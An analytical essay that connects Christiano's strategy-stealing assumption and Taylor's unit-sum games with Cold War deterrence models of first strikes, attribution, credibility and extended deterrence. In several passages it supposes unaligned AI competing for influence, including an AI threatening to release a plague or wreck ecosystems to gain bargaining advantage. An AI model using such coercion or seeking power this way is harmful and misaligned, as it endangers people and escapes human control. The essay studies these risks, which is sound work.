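# Can the threat of retaliation replace defense in preserving each group's share of influence?

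## Why destruction threatens shares of influence, and how retaliation might protect them

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to come out worse if it does. Governments and scholars developed most of its vocabulary for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but deterrence might also solve a problem that writers on the long-run future have since encountered. They start from the argument that if groups compete equally well, each should keep roughly the share of influence it began with, meaning the fraction it holds of all resources and power over the long-run future. This argument is much less reassuring if some group has an offense-dominant weapon, one that uses far fewer resources to destroy a target than defending it would take. Where defense is hopeless, a threat of retaliation is one of the few things that might still prevent such a weapon's use.

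### How copying keeps shares constant

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano supposes that unaligned AI (AI systems with goals that people did not intend) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He would like to conclude that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving things humans like. He divides the humans into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at acquiring influence. Each group is then in the same position as the AI, so the 99 human groups and the AI should all expect the same amount.

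This works only if human groups can copy whatever the AI does, a premise Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want. For example, an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one, with the money going to the humans. Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough that people can mostly act on it and then worry about the exceptions.

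He takes the symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for what she called unit-sum games. In such a game, each of $n$ players submits one action and then receives a share that depends on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact about the world. The shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares in the same way. Taylor proved that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for a whole number $k$ above 1, can secure at least $(k-1)/k$ of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is.

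In the proof, the coalition copies its opponents. The players outside the coalition make up at most $1/k$ of the total, and the proof treats them as one block with a known, possibly randomized, policy. The coalition divides itself into $k-1$ blocks of the same size, plus a few leftover players who can do anything. Each of the $k-1$ blocks plays the opponents' policy, randomizing independently. By symmetry, all $k$ blocks have the same expected share. Shares sum to one, so the opponents' expected share is at most $1/k$, and the coalition gets the rest in expectation. Christiano's example of 99 human groups against one AI is the case $k=100$.

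The theorem protects only majorities. Taylor also constructed a symmetric game in which the players who pick the most popular action split the whole prize. Any coalition with more than half the players can agree on an action at random and take almost all of it, so a minority has no guaranteed share even in a world without weapons.

A game with five players and two colors shows that the majority's guarantee of one half cannot be improved. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common color pays one dollar, and those who picked the rarer color split the money (if all five pick the same color, no one pays). Two players can team up and pick one of each. The pair then gains three dollars if the other three all pick the same color, and half a dollar if they split two and one. Adding one to each payoff and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game in which three of the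 five players, 60% of the total, can guarantee themselves exactly half. With 34 colors and 101 players, a team of 34 who each pick a different color also holds the other 67 to exactly half, although those 67 are just short of two thirds of the players. So the guarantee rises in steps, from one half to two thirds to three quarters, and a coalition between two steps is guaranteed only the lower one.

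### What an attack does to the shares

Taylor's players can take from one another but cannot destroy anything, because the shares add up to one by definition. Suppose that groups A and B hold 50 units each, and that B can spend 2 units to destroy 25 of A's. A then has 25 of the remaining 73 units and B has 48, so A's share drops from 50% to 34% and B's rises to 66%.

B is poorer than before in absolute terms, and still it has gained. Let an attacker hold a fraction $b$ of everything, spend $c$ and destroy $d$ of what others own. Its share rises from $b$ to $(b-c)/(1-c-d)$, and a line of algebra turns the condition for a gain into

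$$b\,(c+d) > c.$$

The attacker's share grows whenever its spending is a smaller fraction of the total loss than the share it started with. Between equals ($b = 1/2$), any weapon that destroys more than it costs is enough. B's weapon destroys 12.5 units for each unit spent, so it would increase the share of any group holding more than about 7.4% of the total. A group with 1% needs a weapon that destroys more than 99 times its cost. That ratio is hard to reach with tanks, but perhaps not with an engineered pathogen.

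The loss to the world looks even smaller in the long run. Christiano argues that present decisions hardly change the total resources available, because these depend mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Present decisions mainly change how much weight different preferences carry, or cause extinction. If he is right, the 27 units lost are trivial compared with everything still unclaimed, while B's increase from 50% to 66% applies to all of it. For B, the attack is then nearly a transfer of influence from its rival.

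This attack doesn't violate the strategy-stealing assumption as Christiano words it, because A had the same strategy available and could have struck B first. Either group could have taken 66% this way, but not both, and once B has fired, A can no longer go first. Before anyone moves, symmetry still gives each group an even chance of being faster, so each group's expected share stays at 50%. But A can no longer be sure of ending up near that share. With a more powerful weapon, each group would go from a secure half to an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

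The problem does not arise in Taylor's game because all players act at once and nobody gets a second move. Even if her players could burn resources, dividing each player's holdings by the surviving total would restore a unit-sum game, and the theorem would still guarantee the majority its share of what survives. A group's share can collapse only if its opponent can destroy resources and can do so before the group responds.

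### Where Christiano's list comes close

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and rates the difficulty of aligning AI at all as the most important. Three others resemble the case of A and B. They involve groups that differ in their ability or willingness to use destruction, and this difference also means the groups no longer have an even chance of being first.

One asymmetry is human fragility. An aligned AI has to keep humans alive, both because they want to live and because they still have to work out what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't have this constraint, and can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano notes that the asymmetry might run the other way, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure.

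As an example of value-sensitive bargaining, he imagines a world where 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y. The Y-agents may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the X-agents have no way to copy that strategy. He has no strong view on how serious this is but can imagine it being "a big deal". Retaliation would also rely on a threat to destroy, so the kind of threat that might preserve each group's share could also raise a 1% group's share to 50%.

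Of the three cases, Christiano worries least about recklessness. Agents who do not care whether the world survives can pursue productive but dangerous strategies, or make commitments, that cautious agents would avoid. His reason is that causing extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident, though he adds that this depends on technology and could change.

He does not discuss retaliation as a remedy for any of them. He closes by saying that a large coalition need not rely on copying, since "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This assumes that the majority finds out in time and can stop the attack, but it may not be able to stop an attack with an offense-dominant weapon.

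In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates failures of the assumption from negative-sum dynamics, such as arms races, which leave every participant worse off than some available alternative. He sees coordination as the standard remedy for these dynamics, since nobody wants the waste. B's attack doesn't fit neatly into either category. It wastes 27 units, but B prefers the result, so B has no reason to agree not to attack unless something makes the attack unattractive to B as well.

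### How bad the prospects for defense are

All this would matter less if defense took few resources, but opinions differ on whether it does. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level) would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones, partly because offense has the advantage. He does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to close the gap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would lower the barriers for rogue actors seeking to cause a catastrophe. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk is more hopeful about the far future and sees perhaps an 80% chance that conflict in space favors defense. But the same commenter says that someone with very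 few resources could destroy everything through vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy whatever it reached.

None of these is a measurement, and a weapon can favor offense in one domain and be weak in another. But one offense-dominant weapon is enough for the arithmetic of A and B to apply, so an 80% chance of safety "in most respects" still leaves considerable risk.

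### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Defense*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) set out to combine two ideas that strategists had kept apart. Defense reduces what an enemy is able to do, while deterrence influences what the enemy intends to do. Snyder saw that deterrence need not depend on threats. Deterrence by denial, which he described as "having the capability to deny the other party any gains" (quoted in Royal Australian Navy, 2025), prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. If A builds shelters strong enough that B's 2 units would achieve nothing, A deters by denial. If A leaves its 25 units exposed and makes clear that it will retaliate if B attacks them, A deters by punishment.

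Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, traces the distinction between denial and punishment to a monograph Snyder published in January 1959, where Snyder conceded that no one can draw a sharp line between the two. Yamashita also draws from it that a response by denial is likely but does limited damage, whereas punishment can do enormous damage but is less likely, because the punisher has reason to hesitate if the other side can hit back again. This contrast matters a good deal for A and explains the concern with credibility, the degree to which an adversary believes that a threat would be carried out. Formal models address how likely and how painful retaliation must be to stop an attack.

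The remaining terms come from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. A first strike here means an attack meant to destroy the opponent's ability to hit back. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara insisted that a state has a first-strike capability only if it can eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not if it can merely shoot first. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with great damage after absorbing such an attack. McNamara called this "assured destruction" and said it must be both real and believed. When both sides have it, this is called mutual assured destruction.

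McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. On his figures, the United States could lose four fifths of those weapons and still carry out its threat to retaliate. Second-strike capability is therefore much easier to have than a defense of equal quality, which would have to stop nearly every incoming weapon.

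McNamara also kept the two tasks apart in his planning. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, he listed Assured Destruction separately from Damage Limiting, which meant using offensive and defensive means to reduce the harm an enemy could do. Attacks on the opponent's weapons, which strategists call counterforce, limit damage but also threaten the opponent's second strike, and McNamara observed in the memorandum that each side seemed to regard the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat.

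### A threat in place of a shield

If group B attacks first, a second-strike capability means group A can still copy the attack after suffering it. Retaliating would be ruinous, and it could even up the shares only by shrinking B. But if B expects retaliation, it may never attack. Then neither group destroys anything, the holdings stay at 50 and 50 apart from the resources used to keep the retaliatory force ready, and the world behaves like one of Taylor's unit-sum games. This fits a suggestion that the researcher Wei Dai made in the comments under Christiano's essay: treat strategy-stealing as a condition to work toward, and look for whatever would make it true. Christiano agreed that this research goal could use its own name.

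The threat of retaliation works only as long as nobody has to carry it out, which is both its appeal and its difficulty. A's weapons must survive an attack, A must know who attacked, and A must be willing to strike back. B must also have something it would mind losing, which we can't assume of an AI system. If B attacks anyway, A's 25 units are gone whatever A does next, so A has to decide whether to retaliate after the threat has already failed at its only purpose, preventing the attack.

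## Models of when a threat of retaliation prevents an attack

Suppose that group B is deciding whether to attack group A. Compared with leaving A alone, B gains $G$ if it attacks and A does not retaliate, and loses $L$ if A does. Let $q$ be the retaliation probability, the chance that A strikes back, as B estimates it. B attacks only when

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L.$$

The threat therefore prevents an attack if $L$ is larger than $G(1-q)/q$, or equivalently if $q$ is larger than $G/(G+L)$. Both $G$ and $L$ can be measured in money, territory or shares of influence.

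The probability of retaliation is $q = s \times a \times w$, where $s$ is the chance that A's forces survive an attack, $a$ the chance that A then identifies the attacker, and $w$ the chance that A then chooses to strike back. With $s=0.9$, $a=0.8$ and $w=0.7$, $q$ is 0.504. If B would gain 10 from an attack without retaliation, the threat deters B only if B expects to lose more than 9.8 if A retaliates. If B cuts $s$ to 0.5, $q$ falls to 0.28 and the loss must exceed 25.7.

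These values are only illustrative. Analysts estimate $s$ by simulating nuclear exchanges, $w$ from experiments and $a$ from past attacks where it was unclear who was responsible. But the example shows how much one weak factor can weaken the threat. The required loss rose by a factor of 2.6 although $s$ fell by less than half, and at $q=0.05$ it would be 190. B cannot lose more than everything it has, so below some value of $q$ no threat is large enough. A also cannot make up for one weak factor by perfecting the others. If B thinks there is only a 10% chance that A would choose to strike back, then $q$ cannot exceed 0.1 however well A hides its missiles.

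### Attacking out of fear

The condition above assumes that B can count on peace if it doesn't attack. But if B thinks that A may attack, leaving A alone is also risky, and B might strike even if it has nothing to gain.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out when this happens. He was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, and he compared two options, "Wait" and "Strike", for the United States and the Soviet Union. The side that waits gets either peace or the consequences of suffering a surprise attack. He called the likelihood of attack at which a side is indifferent between the options its critical risk:

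$$\text{critical risk} = \frac{\text{value of no war} - \text{value of striking first}}{\text{value of no war} - \text{value of being struck first}}.$$

Suppose that a side loses nothing if there is peace, 60 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability of an attack, so it prefers to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If it would lose 95 by striking first, the threshold is 95%.

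The side that strikes first suffers losses from the other side's surviving forces, so $s$ matters here a second time. If A's forces are so exposed that B would lose 10 by striking first, B would do so at a 10% risk of being attacked. Ellsberg warned that if the critical risk were low enough, the Soviet Union could rationally strike in response to even highly ambiguous signs of an American attack, which any warning system produces from time to time.

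Fear of attack can also reinforce itself. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could drive a small initial probability of attack upward through a "multiplier" effect, because each fears what the other fears. In a made-up example, each side believes that one in ten possible governments on the other side would attack in any case. Another two in ten would attack if they put the risk of being attacked above 5%, four in ten above 25%, and the last three in ten above 60%. The risk is at least 10%, so the governments with a 5% threshold attack. That raises the risk to 30%, so those with a 25% threshold attack too. The risk is then 70%, so the rest attack, which brings it to 100%. If both sides had forces secure enough to raise all the thresholds to 95%, the risk would have stayed at 10%.

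This is why adding weapons does not always strengthen deterrence. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put vulnerable, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. They would slightly increase Soviet losses after a Soviet first strike, since a few might survive it, but they would do much more damage if the Americans fired first. Suppose Soviet losses rise from 60 to 62 if the Soviets strike first, and from 100 to 150 if the Americans do. The Soviet critical risk then drops from 60% to 41%. The American critical risk also drops, because striking first now looks better to the Americans, and this gives the Soviets more reason to expect it. Ellsberg preferred submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and hardened or mobile missiles, which are hard to destroy but do little to improve a first strike.

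McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, argued that the incentive to strike first depends on how many enemy missiles each missile fired can destroy. If both sides have dispersed, hardened missiles with one warhead each, an attacker uses up more than one missile for each one it destroys, so a pessimistic planner on either side would rather let the enemy attack first. If each missile can destroy two, a side with 100 missiles can fire 50, destroy the opponent's 100 and keep 50 in reserve. McGuire thought a world with only such missiles had "the potential for disastrous instability".

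In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) doubts that wars start this way. He argues that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a distorted reading of July 1914 and Pearl Harbor. In 1914, mobilization schedules supposedly dragged Europe into a war nobody wanted. The attack on Pearl Harbor followed American demands that both governments knew made war very likely. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents or surprise attacks driven mainly by military considerations have been the primary causes of modern wars. This is a good reason not to expect surprise attacks between groups with no quarrel. It is less reassuring about groups that do have one, because a political crisis would raise each side's estimate of the risk.

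### Weapons that deter and weapons that invite preemption

Chassang and Padro i Miquel model both greed and fear as motives for attack in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, a 2008 working paper published as a journal article in 2010. Two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack. As long as both choose peace, they receive its benefits and choose again, and permanent peace is worth $V$ to each. War begins once either attacks. A group gets $F$ if it attacks a peaceful opponent, $W$ if both attack at once and $S$ if it suffers a surprise attack, with $F > W > S$. The motive of greed is $F - V$, the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent. The motive of fear is $W - S$, the gain from preempting an opponent who is about to attack.

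If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever $F \le V$, and fear plays no role. The result changes when each group instead sees its own slightly inaccurate signal of the value of peace. Each then has to guess what the other has seen and how it will react, so neither can be sure that the other will stay peaceful. For two equally armed groups, peace lasts only if

$$F + (W - S) < V.$$

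The $W - S$ term remains even as the signals become arbitrarily accurate, so a tiny amount of doubt is enough for fear to have its full effect.

More destructive weapons lower all three war payoffs. They always reduce greed, because they make even a successful attack less rewarding, but they may increase fear if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack most. The invented numbers below illustrate both effects, with peace worth 100.

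| Weapons | $F$ | $W$ | $S$ | $F+(W-S)$ | Peace if the value is common knowledge | Peace if groups see separate signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80 | 50 | 35 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate | 70 | 30 | −10 | 110 | Yes | No |
| Very destructive | −80 | −90 | −95 | −75 | Yes | Yes |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could reconcile the view that nuclear weapons kept the superpowers from fighting directly with the view that semi-automatic rifles fuel civil wars in Africa. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) uses a bargaining game and also finds that the probability of conflict does not consistently rise or fall as its cost increases.

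The bottom row depends on Chassang and Padro i Miquel's assumption that when arsenals are very large, it matters little whether a group suffers a surprise attack or attacks at the same time, because both groups are ruined either way. This assumption fits mutual assured destruction but not an offense-dominant weapon that could wipe out the opponent's means of retaliation, since the group that used it first might escape almost unharmed. $F$ and $W - S$ would then both be large, and extra destructive power would make peace harder to keep.

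In this model, arming one group more heavily can make peace easier to sustain when the groups receive separate signals. The stronger group has little to fear and the weaker group gains little by attacking first, so both have less reason to preempt. The weaker group must still keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. With common knowledge, arming one group more heavily always makes peace harder to sustain, because the stronger group is more tempted to attack.

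### Would the victim really strike back?

So far $w$ has been an assumed number, but any value above zero is hard to justify if A decides by weighing consequences, since retaliation cannot undo the attack and may provoke another. If B follows this reasoning, $q$ is zero even when $s$ and $a$ are perfect.

The usual argument for deterrence thus assumes that B is rational when deciding whether to attack, but that A is not when deciding whether to retaliate. Zagare (2023) calls classical deterrence theory logically inconsistent. With Marc Kilgour, he built an alternative, Perfect Deterrence Theory, in which players are always rational, but under some conditions they cannot avoid war. Other theorists have tried to change the situation so that A would choose to retaliate, or so that retaliation would not depend on A's choice.

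**Leaving something to chance.** Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a threat can work even if the threatener would never choose to carry it out, provided the final decision is partly out of its hands. Once a crisis puts forces on alert, a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread maneuver may start a war that neither government wants. An aggressor who does not expect deliberate retaliation may still hesitate to start such a crisis.

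Schelling's example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This is believable because the danger has already begun, but the car may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply. Schelling worked out when such a threat is worth making. Suppose that the opponent gains 1 by defying the threat and loses 19 if punished, so the chance of punishment must exceed 5% for the threat to work. The threatener gains 1 if the opponent gives in and loses 99 in a disaster. If the risk of an accident while the opponent is complying is a tenth of the threatened chance of punishment, the threat is worth making up to a 10% chance. If the risk is a quarter of that chance, the limit falls to 4%, which is below the 5% needed to make the opponent give in, so no threat is worth making.

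Better engineering therefore cannot remove the risk without weakening the threat. Schelling compared an aggressor who survives a crisis to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and has learned nothing about the odds of the next.

**Reputation.** A might retaliate to show future attackers that its threats are real. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) lists this among the reasons a victim may want to strike back, along with interrupting an attack in progress and a taste for vengeance. Reputation is the strongest reason to retaliate when attacks are small and may recur. After a devastating attack, A may have no future to protect and no one left to deter, so its threat has to rest mostly on vengeance. A group that worries about its reputation also has a reason to fight over things it hardly values. Gavin connects the American bombing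 of North Vietnam to Schelling's ideas about graduated force, since the bombing was meant to send signals and change incentives rather than defeat an army.

A can delegate the decision whether to retaliate to someone who will not reconsider. The forum post *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”* quotes Schelling's observation that a business that uses a collection agency makes itself unavailable to hear its debtors' pleas or threats. Likewise, a government could authorize commanders to retaliate if its leaders die. This also protects against an attack on the leadership, but it increases the number of people who could start a war, and Ellsberg counted unauthorized action by subordinates among the ways deterrence might fail.

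**Automated launch.** A machine that fires when its sensors detect an attack would push $w$ close to 1. If it fired before the enemy's missiles landed, it would also raise $s$. But A would then depend on the sensors never being wrong. A system with a 1% chance each year of firing on a false alarm has about a 40% chance of doing so within fifty years. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling put survivability first and wanted forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. Automation on both sides adds another danger. Commenters on the forum post compare commitment to ripping out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which wins for whoever does it first but guarantees a crash if the other driver has already done the same.

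Each British prime minister handwrites identical "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, saying what to do if a nuclear attack has obliterated Britain and killed everyone in authority. According to Forces News, each submarine keeps its letter in a safe inside another safe, and as far as anyone knows the letter can give only one of four instructions. This list of options is unofficial. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the Ministry of Defence answered a freedom of information request by saying it held no information on the options.

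The letters record the prime minister's decision before any attack, so a prime minister killed in one cannot reverse it. They do not make retaliation certain, though. Adversaries cannot read the letters, so a prime minister can write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence, and an adversary who understands this has to guess. Even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter a nuclear attack, because $q$ only has to exceed $G/(G+L)$, and $L$ is enormous. The danger is that a commander who mistakes a communications failure for the destruction of Britain might carry out instructions for a war that has not happened.

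### When there are several suspects

All of these devices assume that A knows whom to retaliate against. The simple way to allow for doubt is to multiply by $a$, as in the formula for $q$. Baliga and colleagues show that when there are several possible attackers, the chance of identifying one depends on how the others behave, an important effect that this method leaves out.

In this model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender then sees an ambiguous signal, so she may miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. She gains by retaliating against the culprit and loses by retaliating against an innocent party, so she retaliates against a suspect only if she is sufficiently confident of its guilt. Each potential attacker knows how much it would gain from a strike, and strikes if that gain outweighs the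 *increase* in its risk of retaliation.

Deterrence depends on how much an attack increases the probability of retaliation. Suppose that B faces retaliation with probability 0.504 if it attacks and 0.2 if it does not, because A often blames it wrongly. Attacking then raises the probability by only 0.304, and to deter a gain of 10 the loss from retaliation must exceed 22.9 instead of 9.8. False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish groups that do not attack. An automated system that fires at the wrong target weakens deterrence in this way, in addition to the harm it does.

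If a third group, C, starts attacking more often, A suspects C more and B less after any ambiguous attack. A therefore retaliates less against B, and B attacks more. For example, suppose A retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure who attacked. If a signal fits B and C equally well and both attack equally often, A is 50% sure of each and does nothing. If C attacks three times as often as B, A is 75% sure of C and punishes it after every such signal, including when B was responsible. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States instinctively retaliated against Russia and China after every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

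The effect is self-reinforcing, like the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but Baliga and colleagues prove that their game always has exactly one equilibrium. Suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others, so if all of them double their attacks, none becomes less suspect. Aggression by one group spreads to the rest, but the expectation of widespread attacks is not enough to sustain them.

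Better intelligence can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Deterrence improves if the defender detects more attacks without becoming worse at identifying the attacker, has fewer false alarms, or fails to detect an attack she would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. It can get worse if she detects more attacks she cannot attribute, or requires too much certainty before retaliating. Suppose a defender needs 60% confidence to retaliate and, after a certain kind of attack, is always 70% sure that it was B. She retaliates every time. If a new method leaves her 90% sure in half of these cases and 50% sure in the other half, she retaliates only in the first half, and B escapes retaliation for about 36% of the attacks of this kind that it commits.

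She could avoid this by committing in advance to retaliate in the doubtful cases too, and Baliga and colleagues find that commitment generally improves deterrence. But the best policy is tougher only after some signals. It may call for less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and for extra toughness toward the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. This is a strong argument against a simple automatic trigger in a world with many armed groups. The model assumes that a victim wants to strike back whenever she knows who is guilty, so it does not address whether she would strike back at all.

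### Threats on behalf of others

A group too small or too exposed to keep its own retaliatory force might rely on a stronger protector. But extended deterrence, a threat to retaliate on behalf of someone else, is less credible than a threat to avenge oneself. A devastated victim gains nothing by striking back but may also have little left to lose, while a protector that has not been attacked can lose everything. Zagare counts attacks on an ally among those that are very difficult to deter.

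West Berlin was the hardest Cold War case for deterrence because it lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by Warsaw Pact forces that the Western allies could not match. It was hard to believe that an American president would start a nuclear war over the city when the Soviet Union could answer in kind. Schelling described the American troops in Europe as a "trip wire", meant to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether it wanted that or not. He described a series of such wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war, and the chance rose as the enemy advanced.

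Even a small chance of general war may be enough to protect an ally. Suppose that B would gain 10 by seizing the ally, that the ally is worth 20 to its protector, and that each would lose 1,000 in a general war. The protector would not knowingly lose 1,000 to save 20, but it would accept a risk of war of up to about 2% rather than give up the ally. A risk of about 1% is enough to stop B, so any risk between the two protects the ally. If the ally is instead worth 20 to B and 10 to the protector, no risk that the protector would accept is enough to stop B. The guarantee therefore depends on which side values the ally more, and an attacker has good reason to pretend that it values the ally more than the protector does.

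Schelling applied this reasoning in a 1961 memo on Berlin that President Kennedy read. According to Gavin, he recommended planning any nuclear use for its effect on Soviet perceptions of risk and treating the destruction of targets as incidental. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six and the Americans might answer those with twelve, until one side decided to seize the advantages of a first strike. This is again the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but here it would be created deliberately. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a crisis in which neither state would launch a nuclear first strike to keep what is in dispute, but both may fight a conventional war over it that could turn nuclear.

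A protector could instead promise to stop the fighting, without punishing anyone. Chassang and Padro i Miquel studied such a promise for two equally armed groups. An immediate intervention would prevent the war, but a late one also spares the attacker the long, painful conflict that might have deterred it. If fear is the main problem, promising a late intervention can still help, because a group that expects rescue has less reason to strike first. It helps when the victim of a surprise attack would keep falling further behind as the war went on. When the victim can fight back effectively, a late rescue mostly protects the attacker from retaliation.

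## Models of whether deterrence keeps shares constant

The condition for deterrence, $q > G/(G+L)$, works with any measure of gain and loss, but the choice of measure changes the answer a great deal. A group can lose half of what it owns and keep its share if the others also lose half, and its share can shrink without any loss if others grow. The numbers in the examples below, like those in the first example of A and B, are made up to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

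In that example A and B held 50 units each, and B spent 2 units to destroy 25 of A's. That left A with 25 units (34%) and B with 48 (66%). Suppose each group has weapons for only one attack, and A now spends 1 unit to destroy 25 of B's. A then has 24 units and B has 23.

### Two groups that care about shares

Retaliation raises A's share from 34% to 51%. If A wants the largest share it can get, it will strike back even without a desire for revenge or concern for its reputation, so $w$, the factor that was hard to account for in classical deterrence theory, is close to 1. As with a first attack, striking back increases A's share as long as its remaining share is larger than its spending as a fraction of the total loss, which here is 1/26, or just under 4%.

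But B hardly suffers. It started with 50% and ends with 48.94%, so retaliation costs it about one percentage point, whereas an unanswered attack would have gained it almost sixteen. The threat deters B only if

$$q > \frac{65.75-50}{(65.75-50)+(50-48.94)} \approx 0.94.$$

Even if A's forces were certain to survive and A were certain to strike back, A would need a better than 94% chance of identifying the attacker to deter B. The value of 0.504 in the earlier example of $q$ is far too low. B suffers even a small loss only because of the assumption that A's strike uses fewer units than B's. If A also had to use 2 units, both groups would end with 23 and B would be back at exactly 50%. Equal devastation leaves both shares unchanged, so no uncertain threat of it could deter a share-seeking group.

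A could threaten to do more damage than it suffered. If its one unit of spending destroyed 36 of B's 48 units, A would have 24 units and B would have 12, a third of the total. The threshold then falls to about 49%, just below a $q$ of 0.504. So deterrence between share-seekers depends on A being able to retaliate disproportionately after losing half of what it had. It also depends on B having no weapons left. If B could attack again as effectively as before, it would spend 2 more units, destroy everything A still owned and finish with 100%.

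### Groups that care about absolute resources

If groups care about the number of units they hold rather than their share, B has no reason to attack, because attacking reduces its holdings from 50 to 48 even if nobody retaliates. A has no reason to retaliate either, because doing so reduces its own holdings from 25 to 24 and recovers nothing it has lost.

| | B wants a larger share | B wants more units |
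|---|---|---|
| **A wants a larger share** | A would retaliate, but B attacks unless $q$ exceeds about 94% | B does not attack |
| **A wants more units** | A would not retaliate, and B attacks | B does not attack |

The bottom left cell is the worst for A, and A can avoid it by convincing B that A cares about shares, whether or not this is true. B may find this hard to check. McGuire thought the problem of estimating one's own preferences between damage to oneself and damage to the enemy was "virtually insurmountable", to say nothing of estimating the adversary's.

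McGuire's proposals assumed that both superpowers cared about absolute losses. He suggested that both would benefit from a one-for-one trade of lives that cut potential deaths from perhaps 150 million to a level still adequate for deterrence, perhaps 10 to 50 million. Two equal countries that cared only about their shares would see no benefit in this, because equal losses would leave their shares unchanged at either level.

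Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether states seek absolute or relative gains. Part of the answer may lie in a state's circumstances more than in its preferences. A state that cares only about its own gains still has to watch its rival's gains if the rival could turn them into force.

### Whether the total is fixed

Christiano argues that present decisions hardly change the total resources available. If he is right, a group with a share $b$ of a total $T$ can expect to end up with about $bT$. Even a group that cares only about its own absolute holdings, and bears its rivals no ill will, would then act as if it cared about its share once it looked far enough ahead.

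The reasoning fails if a war can end civilization, because a group's share would then be worthless. Suppose an unanswered attack has no chance of ending civilization, but an attack followed by retaliation has a 30% chance. B's expected share after retaliation is then about 34% instead of 49%, and the threshold for $q$ drops from 94% to 50%. A permanent loss of 30% of $T$ would have the same effect on a group that values its holdings in proportion to their size.

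This danger also affects A's decision. If A does nothing, it keeps 34%. If it retaliates, it gets 51% multiplied by the chance that civilization survives, which is better only while the risk of extinction is below about 33%. Above that, A would rather accept its loss, so its threat is not credible. The risk of extinction therefore helps deterrence only up to a point. If B's first attack itself carried more than a 24% risk of extinction, B would expect to gain nothing from it, and A would not need to threaten retaliation. This assumes that both groups expect to share the catastrophe. An AI system that someone could restore from copies might estimate its own risk as much lower.

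In a comment thread titled *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagree about how often the total to be shared can change. Greenblatt thinks that if people had almost completely solved AI alignment, the contest would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Wei Dai replies that large wars could destroy or degrade significant parts of what the universe has to offer, and that the possibility of such a war means the game isn't unit-sum even if none happens. He adds that the more altruistic side can't copy some of the other side's strategies, such as threatening mutual destruction to get a better bargain.

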